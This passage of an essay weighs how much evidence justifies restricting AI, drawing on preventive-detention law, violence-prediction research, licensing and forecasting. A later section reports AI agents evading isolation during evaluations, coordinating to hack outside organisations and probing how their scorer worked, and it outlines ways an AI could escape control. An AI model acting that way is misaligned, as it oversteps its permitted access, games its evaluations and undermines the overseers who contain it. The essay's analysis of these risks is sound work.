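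The comparison is common in informal debate. A careful supporter could argue that jailing the man does him a certain and serious harm to prevent one that might never have happened, and that we accept this because the woman might die if we waited until we were sure. If we will take away a man's freedom to protect one household, we should be willing to take some time and money from a company to protect everybody. The supporter could add that the law can be more patient with people than with machines. If the man does burn down the house, the police can still catch him, and the damage stops at one street. If an AI system is more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might not be able to catch it or contain the damage.

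Jailing a man who threatens harm is as good a counterexample as the cracked bridge to the claim that we must never act before there is proof of harm. Supporters usually also want the example to show that weak evidence is enough to restrict AI. Whether it does depends on what a court has to be sure of before it jails him.

### What a court must be sure of

American law has several ways of dealing with people who haven't yet hurt anyone, and the state has to prove something different in each.

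| | What the state must prove | How sure the court must be |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal threat | The defendant made a threat of violence and at least ignored a substantial risk that it would come across as one | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Attempt | The defendant intended the crime and, in many states, took a substantial step toward it | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Reckless endangerment | The defendant knowingly created a substantial and unjustified risk of death or serious injury | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
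| Federal detention before trial | The defendant probably committed a serious crime, and no conditions of release would keep other people safe | Probable cause for the crime, clear and convincing evidence for the danger |
| Civil commitment | The person is mentally ill and needs to be in hospital for their own or others' protection | Clear and convincing evidence |

The man in the example would probably face a charge of making a threat. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman of stalking the musician Coles Whalen through online messages, according to the entry on the case in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the state hadn't had to show that he was at all aware of how threatening his messages were.

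Prosecutors don't have to show that the speaker would have carried out his threat, or even that he meant to. A threat is itself a crime, partly because of the fear it causes. Courts need a great deal of evidence that the speaker threatened someone, so it's misleading to say that they jail him without evidence.

The same goes for the other two crimes. If the man drives to the house with a can of petrol, the prosecution has to prove what he did and what he intended. Reckless endangerment doesn't require bad intention. Someone who fires a rifle at a road sign with houses behind it may be guilty even if every bullet lands in a field, but the prosecution still has to prove that he fired, that this put people in danger, and that he knew of the danger.

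Only civil commitment and detention before trial depend on a forecast about a particular person. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets federal courts hold some defendants because of what they might do if released, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family. They had wiretap recordings and two witnesses ready to testify that he had taken part in murder conspiracies. His co-defendant, Vincent Cafaro, called the recorded conversations "tough talk". The majority stressed that the law was narrow. It covered only people arrested for serious crimes and gave them a prompt hearing, a lawyer, the chance to cross-examine witnesses, written reasons and an immediate appeal.

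Civil commitment doesn't require a crime, though the main case on it began with an arrest. In 1975, Texas police arrested Frank Addington for "assault by threat" against his mother, and she asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how sure a court must be before committing someone. It rejected the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", because a mistaken commitment could hurt the individual much more than a mistaken release could hurt the state. It also rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because it doubted that anyone could prove to that standard that a person was likely to be dangerous. It settled on "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the two.

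*Addington* should be more useful than the law of threats to a supporter of restricting AI. The Court accepted a lower standard of proof for commitment partly because requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt might have ruled out action however great the danger was. The supporter can make the same argument about an unprecedented catastrophe, since no evidence available beforehand would prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Two of the Court's other reasons also apply fairly well to AI. Commitment isn't meant as punishment, and doctors and relatives who keep seeing the patient can get a mistake corrected. Restrictions on AI aren't punishment either, and legislators could repeal them, although nobody would be observing an unbuilt model the way a family observes a patient.

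But the U.S. Supreme Court still required more than a better-than-even chance, and it relaxed this requirement only for people who had already done something. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), it allowed states to commit people acquitted by reason of insanity under the "more likely than not" standard. It was less worried in those cases that a court would lock someone up for merely odd behaviour. American courts do act on forecasts, but they are more willing to do so when the person has a proven past act.

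### How good are forecasts of violence?

In *Salerno*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that there is nothing "inherently unattainable" about predicting crime. The research is less encouraging.

In 1966, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold*, New York moved 967 patients from its high-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. Officials had considered them among the state's most dangerous mental patients and had held them for 14 years on average. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes how he and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for about four and a half years. Only 20% assaulted anyone in that time, and the state sent just 24 of them back to a secure hospital.

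The patients had moved to other hospitals rather than straight home, and they were much older than when they were first detained, so the study doesn't show how violent they would have been if released at the start. By the threshold formula, a 20% chance of violence would justify detention if leaving a violent person free were at least four times as bad as detaining a harmless one. But the 20% figure includes assaults that injured nobody, and holding four harmless people for every violent one is harder to justify when detention lasts 14 years.

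Steadman and Cocozza also tested the psychiatrists more directly, by comparing felony defendants whom two court-appointed psychiatrists had rated dangerous with those rated not dangerous. New York courts had found all of these defendants unfit for trial. Over three years, 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants who had returned to the community (14%) were arrested for a violent crime, as were 11 of the 70 "not dangerous" ones (16%). The groups were small, and arrest records miss a lot of violence, but these figures show no sign that the psychiatrists could tell the two kinds of defendant apart.

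Since the late 1980s, many forecasters have used structured tools, which score people on a fixed list of risk factors or guide a professional through one. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples, with nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries and an average follow-up of just over four years. The tools for predicting violence rated 92% of the people who went on to offend violently as moderate or high risk. But in the median sample, only 41% of the people given those ratings went on to offend violently.

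Both figures can be true because the tools also flagged most of the people who didn't offend. If 320 of 1,000 people will offend violently, which matches the median rate in these samples, the tool flags 92% of them, or 294 people. It correctly clears 36% of the other 680 and flags the remaining 435. Of the 729 people flagged, 294, or 40%, will offend. A flag should therefore raise a judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will offend violently only from 32% to 40%. The tool is more useful when it clears someone, because the chance then falls to about 10%.

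False alarms become more common as violence becomes rarer. If only 10 people in 1,000 were going to offend, the same tool would flag about 9 of them along with 634 others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The tool would distinguish the two groups as well as before, but there would be many more harmless people for it to flag by mistake.

Some of those false alarms may have been correct predictions of violence that doctors then prevented by treating or supervising the flagged people more closely. Fazel and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing studies that followed people forward with studies that used old records. They found no difference, but thought only clinical trials could test it properly. They concluded that the tools could roughly sort people into groups, but that nobody should detain, sentence or release a person based on a score alone.

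A decade later, the results were similar. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Given one person who reoffended violently and one who didn't, the four tools with enough good-sized studies to compare identified the reoffender between 64% and 72% of the time. A coin toss would do so half the time. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, so even these figures deserve some suspicion.

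Still, people can sometimes predict violence better than chance without a scoring system. Zeiss, Fenn and colleagues compared patients under an extended 180-day commitment for dangerousness with 31 similar patients who had been held for only 14 days. Over the next one to five years, 61% of the patients given the extended commitment physically assaulted someone, compared with 26% of the others. After decades of following thousands of patients, people predict violence moderately well, but with many false alarms.

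Steadman adds that these forecasts kept public support despite their record partly because the public rarely sees the false positives. People in detention have little chance to show that they would have been harmless, while releases that go wrong get into the newspapers. After a few such cases in Albany in the early 1970s, a local paper questioned whether officials who couldn't recognise dangerous patients should keep their jobs. An AI regulator would be in a similar position, because the public may find out if she wrongly approves a model but would probably never learn that a model she blocked was safe.

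### How AI differs from the man with the threat

The man announced what he was going to do, but most worries about AI involve no announcement. They are about people who might misuse a model and have kept quiet about it, or about a system that turns out to pursue aims its developers never intended. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I will destroy you", but it will also write a ransom note for a crime novel if someone asks for one, so the words alone are weak evidence of a plan. Developers who say that their work could end in catastrophe are giving a warning rather than making a threat, though we may reasonably ask why they continue the work.

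There are also no past human extinctions against which to check forecasts, as Fazel and colleagues could check predictions of violence. Suppose regulators had a test for dangerous models that was as accurate as the tools for predicting violence, and that one model in a hundred was dangerous. More than 98% of the alarms would be false. Regulators might still be right to act on every alarm if acting meant another month of testing, but they would find it harder to defend a permanent ban.

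The psychiatrists who testified about Addington could examine a real person with a history of threatening both his parents, attacking people in hospital and damaging property. Testers can examine existing AI models, which also have a history. But many of the worst fears are about systems that nobody has built yet, and we can learn about those from today's models only as far as the two are alike. A critic might say that restricting such a system is like locking up a man for what his unborn son may do.

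A supporter of restricting AI can reasonably reply that we already restrict some things before they exist. A government can reject the plans for a dam, and would be foolish to wait until it was built. But officials can judge those plans because engineers know a lot about how dams fail, and this reply relies on an analogy with planning permission rather than jail.

Criminal law is an odd place to look for a low standard of proof, because jailing an innocent person is such a terrible mistake. Steadman quotes the traditional maxim that it is better to let 1,000 guilty people go free than to imprison one innocent person. Under the threshold formula, a court that took this literally would convict only if the probability of guilt was above about 99.9%. Supporters who borrow their standard from the criminal courts would need to be about that sure that AI is dangerous before restricting it.

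Defenders of the analogy could fairly object that the 99.9% applies to whether the man made the threat, not to whether he would have lit the fire. This part of the analogy holds, because legislators who make threats a crime know that many of the people they punish would never have gone further. Drunk driving is an even clearer case, because most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. A court needs solid proof that the driver was drunk, but it doesn't need to think that he would probably have killed someone.

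Legislators could likewise make it an offence to train a frontier model without certain safety tests. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the company had trained the model and skipped the tests. Before passing such a law, though, legislators would need some reason to think that skipping the tests was dangerous. For drunk driving, they have accident statistics. The law on threats and drunk driving shows that a government may forbid conduct that usually does no harm, but it doesn't establish whether training a frontier model without the tests is dangerous enough to forbid.

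### If nobody goes to jail

Supporters respond to the concern about imprisoning innocent people by noting that restricting a product doesn't jail anybody. If a regulator holds back a model for six months and it turns out to have been harmless, the company has lost money, but its executives have kept their freedom. Supporters argue that because this loss is so much smaller than wrongful imprisonment, the threshold for acting should be lower.

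This is a good reply to a critic who demands courtroom proof before any regulation. It's also a reason to drop the analogy. The supporter is now arguing that restricting AI requires less proof because it is *unlike* jailing someone, and she doesn't need the example of the man who makes a threat, which mostly distracts from her argument.

The reply also has limits, because a loss that is small for each person can still be large in total. A wrongful conviction may ruin one life, but a restriction that delays a good medicine by a year could lead to thousands of deaths, and the people who die lose more than the executives do. Supporters therefore can't assume that a mistaken restriction does little harm just because nobody is jailed.

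In his *Salerno* dissent, Thurgood Marshall objected that the majority had called detention before trial "regulation" rather than punishment, a label he thought could excuse almost anything. Suppose Congress found that unemployed people committed much of the country's violent crime, and that much of it happened at night. By the majority's reasoning, he argued, Congress could impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on the unemployed, since the aim would be safety and not punishment. The same caution applies to AI. Requiring a company to file a safety report and banning the training of large models are both regulation, but the ban needs much better evidence.

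### Reckless endangerment or a licence?

If the law of threats is a poor model, reckless endangerment looks like a better one. It doesn't require an intent to harm, which most AI developers presumably don't have. It also doesn't require the harm to be likely. Someone who puts one bullet in a hundred-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger has only a 1% chance of killing him, but we would still want to prosecute. Many supporters of restricting AI see its development the same way, as a gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

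In the revolver case, however, a jury can be sure that the risk was 1% because it can count the chambers. Suppose instead that experts have examined the gun and can't agree on whether it's real, with opinions ranging from "it's almost certainly a toy" to "it will probably kill the stranger." We'd still want to stop the man from pulling the trigger, but a jury that shared the experts' doubts would have to acquit him. Reckless endangerment allows the harm to be uncertain, but a court must be sure that there was a substantial risk of it. Disagreement about AI is more like the second case.

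The charge also requires the defendant to have known about the risk, which would be easier to show. An executive who had publicly put the chance of human extinction at 10% could hardly claim to have been unaware of it. But his statement wouldn't prove that he was right, and he could argue that the risk was justified. Surgeons risk killing their patients, and nobody prosecutes them if the operation was worth the risk and the patient agreed to it. An AI company could cite the diseases it hopes to cure, but it doesn't have the consent of everyone it would be putting at risk.

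Prosecution has a more basic drawback as protection because it comes after the act. That's tolerable in the case of the rifle and the road sign, since the prospect of prison deters others from trying it. But prosecution can't protect against a disaster that would leave nobody to hold a trial.

For someone who wants AI restricted before a catastrophe, licensing is a much closer analogy than jailing, and it avoids most of these problems. Makers of new drugs and aircraft already have to show that their products are safe before selling them. Nobody accuses the manufacturer of a crime or has to show that its particular drug is harmful. The regulator decides before the public is exposed, and can change its decision if new evidence comes in. A company whose application fails can do more work and apply again.

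Drug licensing isn't a perfect model for AI, because drug regulators can measure how often a harm occurs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain serious reaction, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. (If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 5%.) No trial can measure the risk of extinction this way. Testers can find out whether a model gives an amateur useful help with a virus, or whether it follows instructions when it appears to be unsupervised, and a regulator would have to judge the danger of catastrophe from results like these. A licence for a frontier model could mean that it had passed the tests we know how to run, which is worth something, but not that the risk of catastrophe had been measured the way a drug's side effects are.

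A critic can add that governments license drugs because drugs have killed people. The United States began to require evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, the year after a liquid form of the antibiotic sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. On this view, governments should license AI when it has a comparable record of harm. But the 1938 law also applied to kinds of drug that had never hurt anyone, and Congress could learn from the sulfanilamide deaths because the country survived them. Anyone who thinks the first AI catastrophe might leave no one to pass a law afterward has good reason not to wait until it happens.

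Most products, such as novels, chairs and spreadsheet programs, can be sold without a licence, and many critics think AI is more like a spreadsheet program than an aircraft. Products that do need a licence can usually cause serious damage that buyers or bystanders have no practical way to check for in advance. Ordinary users clearly can't check a frontier model, but whether one could do as much damage as a bad drug, or far more, depends on evidence about the models.

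## Is the danger from AI still speculative?

Calling the danger from AI speculative might mean that nobody has proved it, or that there is little reason to believe in it. Lack of proof is no objection to precaution, since people take precautions against unproven dangers all the time. But if there is little reason to believe in the danger, that is a real objection, because the evidence then doesn't meet the knowledge condition. A father who keeps his daughter off a frozen pond because the ice might be thin is being careful, but he would be silly to keep her off because a monster might live under the ice. He has no proof of either danger, so something less than proof must make the first precaution reasonable.

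### What makes a harm plausible

European judges had to draw this line in a case about animal feed. In December 1998, the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers were using to make animals grow faster. The same drugs can treat human infections, and officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to people. Pfizer, the world's only maker of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban and lost in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the *Pfizer Animal Health* judgment and the judgment in a similar case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma.

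The experts had disagreed. A Danish veterinary laboratory warned that resistance could spread to people, but admitted there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors weren't yet using that class of antibiotic. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data didn't justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans, and the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

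The judges held that officials may act before harm occurs and without conclusive evidence that the risk is real. But they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. They have to get as thorough an expert assessment as they can. If they reject their own committee's advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

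Nobody had established how serious the danger from virginiamycin was, but there was some evidence for each step by which it could arise. Resistance to antibiotics had appeared around the world, and the Council could cite three studies linking the drug's use in feed to resistance in people. We can test a claim about danger from AI the same way, by breaking it into steps and asking what evidence supports each one.

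The case is a better guide to what the law allows officials to do than to what they should do. The judges asked only whether the Council had made an obvious mistake, and they refused to decide which scientists were right. They might also have upheld a decision to leave the drugs on the market.

UNESCO's ethics commission proposed a similar test in 2005. Its definition calls for action against morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain" (quoted in Bourguignon, 2015, *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament). Harm can be morally unacceptable because, for example, it threatens human life or health or is effectively irreversible. Its plausibility has to rest on scientific analysis that others can review.

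Sources differ on how likely a harm must be to count as plausible. Bourguignon reproduces a scale on which "plausible, supported by some evidence" corresponds to a probability of 10% to 20%. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik thinks plausibility isn't a probability. For him, a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for taking the hypothesis seriously, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a fit with what we already know. A plausible threat can therefore be extremely unlikely. A meteorite hitting a particular house tonight is plausible in this sense, because we know where meteorites come from and some have hit houses. A ghost in the attic isn't plausible, whatever probability someone assigns to it.

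Resnik's reading works better for deciding on precautions. If a harm had to be at least 10% likely to count as plausible, officials would have to ignore a 1% chance of disaster even when a cheap measure was worth taking at 0.5%. Officials can instead use plausibility to decide which harms to consider, then use the action threshold to judge whether a harm is probable enough to justify a particular measure.

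Some governments have agreed to act on even less evidence. In 1990, as Bourguignon reports, the countries around the North Sea promised to act against substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, even if science couldn't show that releasing them caused any damage. The governments knew a good deal about these substances, even when they couldn't connect a particular discharge to a particular harm. A government could treat AI the same way, by restricting systems that have certain dangerous abilities without first showing how the systems would use them.

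Steel would have officials first choose a safety target, such as avoiding any disaster that kills a million people, and then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that they can apply consistently. The level of evidence required can therefore vary from case to case. Suppose they start by acting against any harm that nobody can rule out. Nobody can rule out that a new frontier model would kill a million people, so they must stop it. But nobody can rule out that stopping it would kill a million people either, perhaps by delaying a vaccine, so they must not stop it. The condition is therefore too weak to use. They might then require a known mechanism and some evidence that it works. If only one of the two possible harms meets that condition, they have a usable rule.

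This explains why mere possibility isn't enough, but it doesn't demand proof. Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book, worries that it gives safety too much weight. Steel lets concern for safety influence how scientists weigh the evidence, which general approach regulators follow and which version of the principle they pick, so a technology's possible harms could count against it two or three times. His worry is fair if scientists report a single verdict, such as "unsafe", but it matters less if they report the evidence separately and say where they chose to be cautious.

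### Does the law already demand precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might wipe out humanity. They distinguish between risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but can't estimate, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI among the disputed risks and argue that the precautionary principle applies to those too.

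Their legal argument starts from the Rio Declaration. They think the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to show the kind of threat the declaration requires. They add that the precautionary principle now extends beyond the environment, since European courts have applied it to health and consumer safety. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They derive a duty to act from these sources and the human right to life.

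International lawyers could dispute the derivation. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 1998 ruling by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. If he is right, a state that ignores the danger of extinction by AI would not be breaking this rule, though it might be foolish.

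Other opponents deny that there is a threat. When California was considering a bill on the safety of frontier models, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A critic with this view could add that *Pfizer* and the seabed case concerned things that people could study, such as bacteria and mining equipment. The California bill was partly about models that its own supporters described as "not yet known to exist".

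Druzin and colleagues' argument is weakest where it infers a threat from experts' alarm. That alarm is evidence, and it needn't be unanimous. Bourguignon notes that in a dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may rely on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources. But under *Pfizer*, officials would also need the reasons behind the opinion, and many of the reasons that Druzin and colleagues give are arguments and thought experiments. In one, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything in the universe into paperclips, including people. This thought experiment can show that a badly chosen goal might lead to disaster, but not that any real system tends to behave that way.

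They also compare AI to climate change in the early 1990s, when the scientific consensus was weaker than it is now. Small island states told the climate negotiators that they couldn't wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." That's a powerful reply to anyone who demands certainty, but scientists had already measured the rise in carbon dioxide and understood why the gas traps heat. For AI, we need to look at what people have observed, which has changed a good deal since the California debate.

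### What has already happened

From 11 to 13 July 2026, someone broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents, models that take actions on computers, had probably carried it out. OpenAI gave its account in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

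The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

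On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that people had set up wrongly. Malicious software from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

People who see these incidents as early warnings have a good case. Researchers had argued for years that a system might pursue its goal in ways its developers never wanted. In July, hundreds of agents did this together in the real world, despite measures to keep them apart. Breaches occurred at two leading companies, so one careless team can't explain them all. It also took OpenAI a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, which might be too long if a more capable system did something worse.

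Others see these incidents as ordinary security failures. Both companies were testing hacking, so it isn't surprising that the models hacked something. If a locksmith's apprentice practises on the wrong door because his master gave him the wrong address, we blame the master and check the address next time. On this view, the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, which security experts already know a lot about. An agent looking for how its work will be marked also isn't trying to take over the world. And people discovered the attacks and responded, which they couldn't have done if they had permanently lost control.

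These readings conflict less than they seem to. A badly isolated test explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why so many of them attacked it. The attacks in the July incident support the fear that capable agents will ignore limits that get in their way. However, the security reading is right about the scale of the harm and about the motive. METR's finding does not support the idea that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

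Carnap's requirement of total evidence also applies to what didn't happen. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join in. We also need to know how many evaluations went as planned, because three breaches in five evaluations would be much more worrying than three in 50,000.

Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents are now an established risk, so justifying action against them does not require the precautionary principle. EU law has a separate principle of prevention for established risks, as Bourguignon explains. It is still uncertain how frequent and how damaging such break-ins will be.

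### What testers have measured

Some of the feared harms haven't happened, but people can measure abilities that would make them possible. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

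Hacking ability has also grown. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

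These results make it plausible, by almost any standard, that there will be worse incidents than July's. Agents have already broken into outside systems, and newer models can work for longer and are better at hacking. In the terms of *Pfizer*, an official who expects a more damaging attack is relying on evidence rather than conjecture.

The weakest step in the inference is from what a model can do to what it will do. A model may never do the harm it is capable of, just as almost nobody who could drive a car into a crowd does so. The Institute's simulation helps with this step because it tested what the model did without being asked, but the model might behave differently outside a simulation, and the public version has safeguards.

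The task-length figures also need careful interpretation, because they assume a success rate of only 50%. If a plan requires ten long tasks in a row and a single failure ruins it, a system that succeeds at each task half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing. A system that succeeds nine times in ten has about a 35% chance. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore make a nearly hopeless plan feasible, and a system that can retry failed tasks without being noticed may not need that improvement.

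Critics might still object to any talk of harms that haven't occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) offers a good answer. It separates possible catastrophes that nobody has imagined from those that people have imagined but never seen, and from those that have occurred. It warns against the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones. American insurers already have to avoid this mistake. Under a federal programme on terrorism risk, they have had to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. They could still say something useful about what such an attack would cost them.

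Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI, which they think could temper both exaggerated fears and complacency. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each was. "An AI takes over the internet" is easy to imagine as a single event, but an underwriter would want to know how it gets in, who notices, what they do about it and why that doesn't work. Some frightening scenarios will look less likely once these questions are asked.

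In the basic insurance model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event, so an estimate depends on how often events happen and how large the losses tend to be. The breaches of 2026 give insurers limited data on both for break-ins by AI agents. They don't show how often AI will permanently escape human control, or what that would cost.

### Lasting loss of control and extinction

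The worst fears remain extrapolations. For people to lose control of an AI system permanently, it would have to pursue aims they oppose, gain access to computers they don't want it to use, and keep operating when they try to stop it. We have some evidence from July for the first two steps, but very little for the third. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal tied to one evaluation, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what they had done.

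Druzin and colleagues describe three ways the third step could happen. An AI might copy itself across the internet, leaving no single machine to switch off. It might become so embedded in power grids or the financial system that switching it off would cause a disaster. Or it might hide its abilities until it was too late to stop it. Because these are specific mechanisms, the fear is much better supported than the fear of the monster under the ice. But a critic can reply that defenders will also have powerful AI, that copying a large model takes a lot of computing power, and that running it somewhere else leaves traces.

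Lasting loss of control is plausible on Resnik's account, because the hypothesis fits what we know about existing systems and has partial precedents. It might also pass the *Pfizer* test if independent experts set out the evidence for each step and were frank about the third step. It would be less likely to pass if an official cited only the July attack and the rising figures for task length, since neither measures whether a system could keep going against determined opposition.

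Extinction would require more than a system that nobody can switch off. Such a system might be a permanent nuisance, like a computer virus that keeps coming back, or it might take over some institutions and leave most people alive. To kill everyone, it would need the means and a reason to use them, or at least enough indifference to let it happen. Druzin and colleagues argue that almost any goal could become dangerous if a sufficiently powerful machine pursued it without regard for people. That may be true, but no break-in so far has tested it, and we can't observe how such a machine behaves before one exists.

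A supporter can fairly answer that we shouldn't demand observations here, because by the time anyone has observed an AI resisting every attempt to stop it, a precaution would be useless. That's a reason to act on weaker evidence about the last steps than about the first, but not to treat evidence for the first steps as if it covered the last. Watching a burglar pick one lock is good reason to believe he can pick others, and probably to buy a better lock, but it's much weaker evidence that he could empty every bank in the country.

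## Can estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe guide policy?

The formulas for the action threshold require a value for p, the probability that the danger is real. The break-ins of 2026 can't be used to estimate p for human extinction, and people's estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should disregard these figures. They object to a government restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful.

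### Where could a probability come from?

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI doesn't have one. Others have suggested as precedents the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

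Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to build reference classes for AI catastrophe. One of them concerns how much of the world's resources a newly superintelligent species takes over. He uses humans as the precedent, with statistics such as the share of land we have modified and the average decline in wildlife populations. The resulting figures run from less than 1 in 10 billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, but their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%. Even people who agreed on the reference class could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 400 because they used different kinds of average.

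A good theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are about technology and politics.

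Estimates based on personal judgment can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey that asked American college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer was 2%. They then gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

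Experts are also sensitive to wording. Portfolio reports that the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The two definitions differ somewhat, but probably not enough to justify a 56-year gap. The researchers' answers on extinction have been steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey notes that the survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is somewhat reassuring, though rewording a question is a milder test than changing the form of the answer.

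Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Such a ban would harm many companies and researchers, and a government would have to give them a better reason than some forecasters' intuition that the chance of catastrophe is about 10%.

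A few weeks later, the law professor Matthew Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He has a point, since a town council that stops people from building beside a river may be relying on a flood forecast that some competent engineers reject. A weaker version of the principle is more defensible. It would require officials to give reasons that the people who lose out can examine and challenge, even if some of them remain unconvinced. A percentage might meet that requirement if an argument supports it, but not on its own. If the council does nothing, it also owes an explanation to the people whose houses may flood.

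### What forecasters have said

The best-known attempt to get careful estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with cash rewards for success, but few changed their minds. Because forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked until then, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

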